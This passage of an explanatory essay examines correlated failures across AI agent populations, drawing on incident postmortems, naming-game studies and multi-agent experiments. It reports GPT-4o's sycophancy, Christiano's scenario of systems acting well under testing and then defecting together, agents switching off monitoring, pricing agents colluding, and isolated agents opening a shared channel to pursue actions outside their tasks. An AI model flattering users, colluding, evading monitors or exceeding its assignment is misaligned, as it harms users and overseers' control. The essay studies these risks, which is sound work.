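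I think the correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models are, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always say about 50%, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no insight or bias beyond their caution. A correlation of zero is therefore the wrong comparison, and the human figures come from other research.

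### How much agreement is too much?

The same difficulty affects most of this research. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that a claim of excessive agreement depends on a baseline, an assumption about how much agreement to expect from independent systems. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will have correlated results even if they have nothing else in common.

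Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the leaderboard data with the exam-design method described earlier, so that the baseline accounted for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This result is inconclusive because question difficulty was estimated from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will classify the affected questions as hard, and the results won't show the shared fault. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, these appeared uncorrelated, but the correlation among them reappeared when models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

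Kohli's study measured difficulty by how much the 100 human labelers disagreed, so the measure did not depend on the models. On the main set of items, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 14% with finer categories of difficulty. So the nine models shared many errors on items that people did not find especially hard. Calling those items difficult for language models would only restate that the models share a fault.

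The baseline problem has also arisen in studies of open-ended writing. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2.

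Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Similar wording does not show that two instances will make the same harmful mistake.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, the broadest comparison, places current models somewhere between fully independent and identical. It tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model, which suggests that customers who write their own instructions may make a population's failures a little less correlated.

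Failures can coincide because the task is hard or because the models share a blind spot. The cause doesn't affect a forecast of the monthly count, because the variance formula uses the total correlation, but it matters to anyone trying to reduce that correlation. Moving half the instances to another company's model will change little if the task is hard for every model, but it could prevent about half of the failures caused by a blind spot that only one family of models has.

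## What makes a whole population change its behavior at once?

The correlation formula measures how strongly failures go together, but it doesn't identify what the failing instances have in common. The instances may share a model, the servers that run it, or the environment they work in. Several companies have published detailed accounts of such failures, most of which began with a change that had looked safe.

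### An update to the model

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all started from the same default personality.

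OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update that made ChatGPT more flattering combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably increased the flattery further, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

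Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A larger trial would not have helped, because flattery scores well when a trial measures approval, and adding users only makes that score more precise. OpenAI had no pre-release test for this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial had gone well.

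By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce it, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. We know how many people the update could reach, but not how much flattery increased, because neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a rate from before or after the update.

### A habit learned in training

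OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update quickly because it had a good earlier version to return to. The habit described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) was harder to remove because it carried over from one model to the next.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to check for those too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming, and only a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later prompted the analysis that led to the cause.

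ChatGPT let users choose a personality. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as with the rest. The overall average doesn't show this difference, but the average would rise if more people chose Nerdy.

While training the Nerdy personality, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal tended to favor answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as the metaphors became more common under those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The habit could then spread further because OpenAI trains models partly on examples that earlier models wrote. A search of the training examples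 for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, as well as unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to limit these mentions.

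A stray goblin in an answer is harmless, but any behavior that a reward favors by accident, including a harmful one, could pass to later models through reused answers. Forecasters who treat each new model as independent of earlier ones will miss this link, and so will customers who hope to escape a fault by moving to the next version.

### Faults in the servers

In August 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces this to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

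The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

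The other two faults began around August 25. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. This bug sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. A workaround had hidden it since December 2024, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

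A small calculation shows how easily an average can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose that Claude normally fails 10% of some set of test questions, and that misrouting raises this to 20%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Testers who knew the normal rate exactly would need about 560,000 questions for that increase to equal two standard errors. With 16% misrouted, about 1,400 questions would be enough, and on the faulty servers alone, about 36. (These figures also assume that the test questions travel the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality tests continuously on its real production systems, to catch errors of this kind.)

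The share of misrouted requests is also a poor measure of how the damage was spread. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the next ones from the same user probably went there too. Suppose each episode has 50 messages, and 1% of all messages are misrouted. If each message is routed independently, about 40% of episodes include a misrouted message, and most of those include only one. If routing sticks for the whole episode, only 1% of episodes are affected, but every message in them goes to the wrong server. Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, but fifty bad turns in a row would be harder to recover from.

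Requests that reached the same model through other companies' cloud services were misrouted much less often. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A forecaster who assumed that identical weights meant identical risk would have overestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 100 for Amazon's customers and far more for Google's.

Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with the change in load balancing. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation among users that the company was throttling its models or had quietly swapped them. Anthropic opened an investigation in the first week of September, according to its status report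 *Model output quality* (2025), and corrected the routing on September 4.

Something similar happened again the next spring, this time in the software around the model. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company identifies three changes, each made for a sensible reason:

- On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
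- On March 26, it tried to save time by deleting old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short. In combination with other changes to the prompt, this made the code worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

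Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The forgetting bug was especially hard to find because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, including those staff used to test the public version.

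### A power cut in San Francisco

Agents can also fail together when their software is working as designed. Waymo's driverless taxis share one driving system, though they are not language-model agents. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. The spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

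A simple queue illustrates why smaller outages gave little warning. The numbers here are invented, since Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car. Suppose the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, a car rarely waits long. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, so a car that joins the queue after two hours will wait 30 minutes. The cars are the same in both cases, and requests have risen by only half.

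Waymo told city officials that its cars coped early in the blackout but overloaded the remote staff as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled during the December power outage. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The same car can stop more than once, so the number of separate cars may have been well below 1,500. Somebody had to retrieve a vehicle by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed one ambulance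 for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Power failed in San Francisco at about 1:09 p.m. (ThaiCERT, *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco*, 2025), and Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service (Mission Local, 2025). The mayor had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. Waymo later sent the whole fleet an update with information about regional outages, so that cars could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Updating every car at once is a fast way to fix a problem, but it would also spread a bad change to the whole fleet.

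### Quiet failures last longer

Some of these failures lasted hours and others months. For comparison, the table also includes a network fault on December 14, 2025 that stopped requests to several Claude models from completing, described in Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

| Failure | What people noticed | Time from start to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude network fault | Requests failed | 78 minutes |
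| Waymo in the blackout | Cars stopped in traffic | About 6 hours, to suspension of service |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | About 5 days |
| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition | 15 days |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Worse answers for some users | 30 days |
| Lower reasoning in Claude Code | Less intelligent work | 34 days |
| Goblins | Odd metaphors | At least 5 months |

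These seven cases are not a fair sample, because companies chose to write about them, and companies naturally respond faster to urgent problems than to harmless ones. The ordering still makes sense, because a company knows within minutes when requests fail outright, but when answers get slightly worse, someone first has to establish that anything has happened.

A fault that is hard to notice can affect more requests than a complete outage. Between August 5 and August 29, 2025, misrouting affected roughly 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If traffic was steady, that equals about 4.6 hours of requests. A complete 78-minute outage would have stopped less than a third as many. A misrouted request usually did less damage than a failed one, but users at least know when a request has failed.

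### Failures that wait for a condition

In all these cases, people could stop the failure and repair it. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how a shared failure might become impossible to recover from. He imagined a society that had handed much of its economy, law enforcement and military to AI systems it did not fully understand. The systems behave well in normal times, but a few fail during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Their failure makes conditions even less like those the other systems were trained on, so more of them fail too.

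Christiano also proposed that systems might fail together because training had produced some that care about gaining influence. While people are in control, the best way for such a system to gain influence is to be useful and look harmless, so it passes every test. Once a crisis is so bad that people could not recover if the systems failed together, good behavior no longer helps them gain influence, and many might stop behaving well at about the same time. Christiano expected people to solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe, and was describing what failure would probably look like if they did not.

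Both versions imply that a good record in normal times cannot be used to put an upper bound on the risk in a crisis. Suppose that agents have run a million episodes a month for three years, with 1 failure in 1,000, and that the dangerous condition has never occurred. The 36,000 failures are enough to estimate the normal failure rate to within about 1% of its value, but the rate under the dangerous condition could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

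The record also provides little evidence about how soon the condition might occur. If it would affect every agent at once, the relevant sample is 36 months, not 36 million episodes. The rule for tests without failures then gives a 95% upper bound of about 8% a month, or 63% within a year. Three years without a crisis are therefore compatible with a crisis being more likely than not in the next year. A forecaster may have other good reasons to think it much less likely, but they have to come from outside the agents' record.

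Waymo is decent evidence for the innocent version of the argument. The company had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience and a procedure that had worked in earlier outages, but neither was enough to predict what would happen when a third of the city lost power. The failure was recoverable, though. Waymo told its cars to pull over, and the fleet was back on the roads the next afternoon.

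None of the cases above supports the sinister version, in which systems seek influence. The published accounts attribute each failure to bad rewards, bugs or overload. Some readers also doubted the argument when it appeared. One argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police the others. We also could not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely, because the leaders would have to coordinate. Another reader replied that close coordination may not be necessary, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves.

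The comparison with world leaders seems weaker for copies of one model. If one copy would turn on its users under a certain condition, most of the others probably would too, even without communicating. A reader who returned to the argument later made a more damaging criticism, that it was too vague to test. The argument does not specify what the failing systems would do, or how to distinguish between a shock people could recover from and one they could not.

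### Would smaller failures give warning?

A natural reply to Christiano is that smaller failures would come before a disaster on this scale, and people would learn from them. Koopman saw the blackout as such a warning. In a Reuters report, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), he called it "just a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a real problem. The warning had some effect. Waymo changed its software and emergency procedures, and the city held a hearing. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI likewise said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

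Christiano wrote that if people are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them before a very large one. The smaller power cuts in San Francisco fit this well. They should have given warning, but the confirmation procedure handled them and so looked safe. Measuring how close the remote staff came to their limit would have given a useful warning, which nobody would get from counting stalled cars.

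People may also learn too narrow a lesson from a fault. After the faults of August 2025, Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive tests and would run them in more places. Six months later, three faulty changes to Claude Code passed its tests and reviews, and two of them lasted more than two weeks. The earlier faults were in the servers, so better checks there did not help much with these faults in the product. With the goblins, OpenAI had the warning in November 2025 and measured the problem correctly, but the next model was already in training by the time it found the cause.

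If AI agents were deliberately hiding their intentions, a large population would make warnings more likely, because the randomness that makes single runs hard to predict would also make it hard for every copy to wait for the right moment. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 100,000 chance that a copy misjudges the situation and acts too early. In a million episodes, we would expect ten mistakes, and if they are independent, the chance of none is about 1 in 20,000. People would still have to recognize these mistakes as warnings, and an agent that switches off a monitoring system with harmful intent may look just like one that does it by accident. OpenAI has already recorded what appear to be accidental cases in its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

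The reply works best for failures that grow gradually and look alarming while still small. It works badly when a system runs perfectly up to some limit and then fails, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of failure will come next.

### When failures only seem connected

Failures that happen close together may not share a cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) lists seven large organizations in the United States that had serious technical trouble within a week in November 2026.

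| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Server upgrade, with a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting hardware |
| November 16 | United Airlines | System outage |
| November 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Technical issue |
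| November 17 | National Security Agency | Scheduled maintenance |

Many people suspected that AI or a coordinated attack had caused the outages. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

Whether seven outages in a week is surprising depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently, at an average of one a week, about 0.4% of years would include a week with seven or more. At two a week, the figure is 21%, and at three a week it is 83%. Nobody has a reliable count, partly because the definition of such an outage shifts. A fault in a hotel chain's sign-in page doesn't usually make national news, but it may do so six days after a global email failure.

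However, the lack of evidence for a link does not show that the outages were independent. AI tools had recently found many security flaws in widely used software, and organizations were hurrying to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the National Security Agency's outage on patches that followed an October alert about the programming language PHP. *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials extended this explanation to the recent outages more generally, and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks gave a similar one.

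Pressure of this kind could make outages more likely everywhere without linking one outage to another, much as a hidden failure rate can rise for every instance at once. It would explain some cases less well than others. Microsoft, for example, began deploying its defective fix in the summer, before the PHP alert, and has not said what the fix was for. To test the explanation, investigators would have to compare organizations that patched in a hurry with similar ones that did not, including the many that had no outage and never made the news.

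## What happens when agents respond to one another?

A shared fault can make a million instances fail together even if they never affect one another. But many agents do affect one another by exchanging messages, editing the same files or trading in the same market. One agent's choice then becomes part of another's input, so the population's behavior depends on how these choices build up as well as on how each agent behaves alone.

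### The naming game

The most precise evidence comes from the naming game, in which a computer repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population. Each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each then sees its partner's word and remembers its last few encounters. No agent knows how many others there are, and the instructions don't mention a group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed that populations of language models still settle on a single word.

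*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how the result depends on the number of agents. The study used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B), each playing only against copies of itself, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each remembered five encounters.

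Querying a model for every choice in a large population would cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then simulated the game by looking up these probabilities. This was feasible because, with two words and at most five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories. The simulated results closely matched those of games played with live models.

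Flint and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with 24 agents for each model and word pair. They compared the agents' individual preferences, shown by their first choices before they had any memories, with the word the group settled on. Some groups amplified their members' preference. Some favored one word although their members started out neutral, and others settled on the word their members had been less likely to choose. For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual preferences, but Qwen and Phi groups tended to settle on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

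Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African", between which single agents were neutral.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse the result. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". The simulations went up to a million agents, according to Quadir's article for City St George's, University of London. A few large populations never agreed, such as the Llama population given "old" and "young".

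The total for a deployment therefore depends on how the agents are grouped. Suppose a million GPT-4o agents play in 100,000 separate groups of ten. About 72% of the groups will settle on "African", with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. If all million play together, every agent will end up using that word. Somebody who knows the group size can easily forecast both outcomes, but a tester who questioned the agents one at a time would have expected 50%.

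### Why large groups become certain

Chance matters less in a large group because the first choices average out. Suppose that agents initially choose words A and B equally often, and that the group settles on A whenever at least 45% of the first choices are A. With 24 agents, bad luck in the first choices will lead the group to B 27% of the time. With 100 agents this happens 14% of the time, and with 1,000 it happens less than 0.1% of the time. The law of large numbers makes the starting point predictable, and the interaction then turns a small advantage into full agreement. (In a real game, chance also affects later choices, especially in small groups.)

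Flint and colleagues describe very large populations with a mean-field approximation, which ignores who met whom and follows only the share of agents with each possible memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term on the right counts agents that lose memory k as they add new encounters. The double sum counts agents that acquire it, weighting each Pₖ(i, j) by xᵢxⱼ, the probability that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j. The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting shares always lead to the same result.

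A simplified game shows how a group can reverse the preference of its members. Suppose that 60% of agents choose A when they have no memories, so a test of such agents would show a clear preference for A. In the game, each agent remembers only its last partner's word. An agent that last saw A repeats it 95% of the time, and an agent that last saw B always repeats B. The share of agents that last saw A, x, then follows dx/dt = −0.05x. After 50 rounds, x falls from 60% to about 5%, and nearly all agents choose B.

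A large interacting population can therefore be more predictable than a small one, but its outcome can't be predicted from how agents behave in isolation. In the naming game, a forecaster can solve this problem by testing one model with each of the 1,365 possible memories and putting its answers into the equation. This isn't feasible for a coding agent, because its record of messages, files and test results has far too many possible states to test.

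The effect of group size seems to persist even with richer communication. In a version where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, neutral agents still produced biased groups, and the bias still grew with the number of agents. Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version.

### Committed minorities

For many combinations of model and word pair, the equation has two stable outcomes, with all agents using one word or all using the other. A population that has already settled on one word may keep using it, even if a new population would settle on the other.

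Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such conventions hold in *Indirect tipping*. They started with a population that agreed on one word, added agents that always chose another, and measured how large this committed minority had to be to change the convention. In small populations, the required share could vary substantially between simulations. Above a certain population size, it settled at a stable value that depended on the model and the two words. A small minority could be enough to switch a population from one word to the other, while switching it back took a majority. For comparison, the paper cites a well-known experiment with people that found a threshold of 25%.

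If the share of committed agents needed to change a convention is stable, a large population is easier to forecast, but only if the forecaster knows that threshold. If the threshold is 20%, committed groups of 5%, 10% and 15% will all fail, and someone who extrapolates from these trials will wrongly expect 25% to fail too. A developer could cause a similar sudden change by accident when releasing an update in stages. If the updated instances always use a new format for shared files, the others may keep the old format until the update reaches a certain share of the population, and then switch together.

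### What each agent can see

The mean-field equation works for the naming game because any agent can meet any other. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes a more general test of when such simplifications are safe. Itkin replaces each language-model agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers, then measures how the error of a forecast based on the average agent changes with the number of agents.

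When agents respond to one another, the error in predicting their aggregate behavior depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all N agents respond to one population-wide signal, such as a published inflation rate, the error falls as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many agents means a tenth of the error. If each community of agents has its own version of the signal, the error stops falling at a level set by the number of communities. A million agents in 20 communities have only 20 independent readings of the signal, which limits averaging in the same way as a shared prompt or server. If agents respond only to their neighbors in a network, the error depends on the pattern of connections and can even grow with the population.

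Averaging can also fail when each agent's reading is distorted independently. Suppose an agent would work 90% of the time if it read the current wage correctly, but works 94% of the time when it overestimates the wage and 84% when it underestimates it. If both mistakes are equally likely, agents work 89% of the time on average, so a forecast based on the correct wage is one percentage point too high, however many agents there are.

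Chance adds a second error. Each agent's probability of working is five points above or below the 89% average, so the average over N agents has a standard deviation of 5/√N points. At N = 25 this is one point, the same as the constant error. Beyond that, the constant error is the larger of the two, so adding agents hardly improves the forecast.

Itkin calculated this turning point for two decisions by DeepSeek agents in a simulated economy. It was about 29 agents for deciding whether to work, where the response to the signal is strongly curved, and about 25,000 for deciding how much to spend, where the response is almost a straight line. In tests with 100 to 3,200 agents, the error for work was already flat and the error for spending was still falling, consistent with the calculation. Nobody has run the test near 25,000 agents.

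These thresholds are rough. A second estimation method put the turning point for work at about 140 instead of 29, using the same data. Itkin also worked out the role of curvature only after two of the five registered predictions about work had failed. The predictions about population-wide and community signals have more support, since they held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from five companies' models. But all of this comes from one independent researcher's work on simulated populations.

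### Groups too large to agree

In another experiment, larger groups of agents were less likely to agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each the current choices of all the others, and asked it to choose again. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that these agents had no memory, no reward and no right answer.

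For almost all the models, the probability of choosing the first option fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first option's share minus the second's, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At a 60–40 split, an agent with β = 2 chooses the larger side 69% of the time, so the majority grows, while an agent with β = 0.5 chooses it 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks.

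To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so full agreement became practically impossible above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested.

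This doesn't contradict the naming game results, because the agents see different things and the researchers ask different questions. Flint and colleagues mostly ask which word a group will choose, while De Marzo and colleagues ask whether it will agree at all. De Marzo and colleagues' formula treats the two options alike, so a group that starts evenly split and is certain to agree may settle on either one. A forecaster has only an even chance of predicting which, as with the earlier coin that has either two heads or two tails.

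The size limit may also be disappearing. Itkin found no such limit for three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and argues that older models had trouble identifying a narrow majority in a long list. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the totals along with the list, its majority force no longer fell with group size. But when GPT-4o was asked only which option was more common, it did no worse with longer lists. De Marzo and colleagues had likewise found little change in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o may therefore identify the majority in a long list but fail to use it when making its own choice.

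If newer models can agree in groups of any size, disagreement will not protect large populations from a collective mistake. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a follow-up study found that agents that behave well individually can agree unanimously on a wrong decision. But communication can also reduce agreement. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents in a network chose between red and blue, and for most of the open models, the largest groups that agreed were smaller when neighbors could talk.

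### Agents that share work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments closer to real work. In one, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. The share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the main version fell as the swarm grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents also worked on shared ones. The merge rate for ten agents would have been a poor forecast of the rate for 80, with an error that depended on the model.

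In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,000. A single agent sending requests at that speed would probably have done little harm, so a test with one agent might have missed the problem.

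Groups can also do worse than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

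The pricing experiments had a more orderly result. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they matched prices to the penny even without direct communication, by reading a public list. These prices might be quite easy to forecast, but not for someone who assumed the sellers would compete.

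### Simulated markets

In financial markets, the main worry is herding, where traders copy others instead of acting on their own information. Herding can be rational for each trader and still bad for the market. Suppose that traders act in turn, and each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. If the first two buy, the third should buy too, even with a tip to sell, because two tips outweigh one. Every later trader is in the same position. The crowd will end up wrong about 16% of the time, however many traders there are, whereas a majority of 1,000 traders who followed their own tips would almost never be wrong. (This assumes that prices stay fixed and that traders follow their own tips when the evidence is balanced.)

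AI traders may herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models. The models relied mostly on private information and made more rational decisions than people (61% to 97%, compared with 46% to 51%, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*). But Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximize profit in situations where following the crowd was the best strategy. A bank might therefore change how its agents respond to the rest of the market by changing one line of their instructions.

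The experiments in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) are less reassuring. AI traders expected recent price trends to continue and acted strongly on those expectations. They also showed the disposition effect, a human tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long. These results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's, because an agent can ignore what other traders do and still buy because the price is rising. Other traders' purchases push the price up, so the agents still influence one another.

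*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes similar patterns in larger simulations. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investors, bubbles formed as optimistic beliefs spread, and extreme price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict. In another study, agents with similar prompts made correlated trades. In a third, models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their input, which looks more like herding than anything in the Federal Reserve experiments. The survey concludes that nobody has tested which of these tendencies dominates in live markets.

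### Mixed and real populations

Almost all the experiments above used copies of a single model, often with identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude, but still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

A mixed group of models may not behave like the average of its members. In the "her" and "his" game, GPT-4o groups and Qwen groups tended to settle on opposite words, but those results don't show what an evenly mixed group would do. Flint and colleagues leave mixed populations and more realistic networks for future work. Itkin's results suggest that the network matters too, since agents that interact mostly with a few partners may form separate communities with different conventions.

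Groups that include people as well as agents are even harder to predict. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups that had to agree on how to describe things. Agreement was 8% stronger with 12.5% agents than with none, weaker at intermediate shares, and strong again at high shares, where people moved toward the agents' wording. A forecaster who had tested only groups with 12.5% agents would have expected adding more agents to strengthen agreement.

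Most of the evidence from agents outside controlled experiments is descriptive. Early studies cited in *Indirect tipping* found that communities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, formed around shared stories. This shows that agents can influence one another on a real platform, but it doesn't provide a rate to use in a forecast.

Many deployed agents work on separate projects for separate customers, and interaction may matter much less for them than shared faults. But the separation is not always reliable. Flint and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by METR of agents that were supposed to run in isolation. The agents discovered a shared channel and developed conventions for communicating within hours, and within days they had converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

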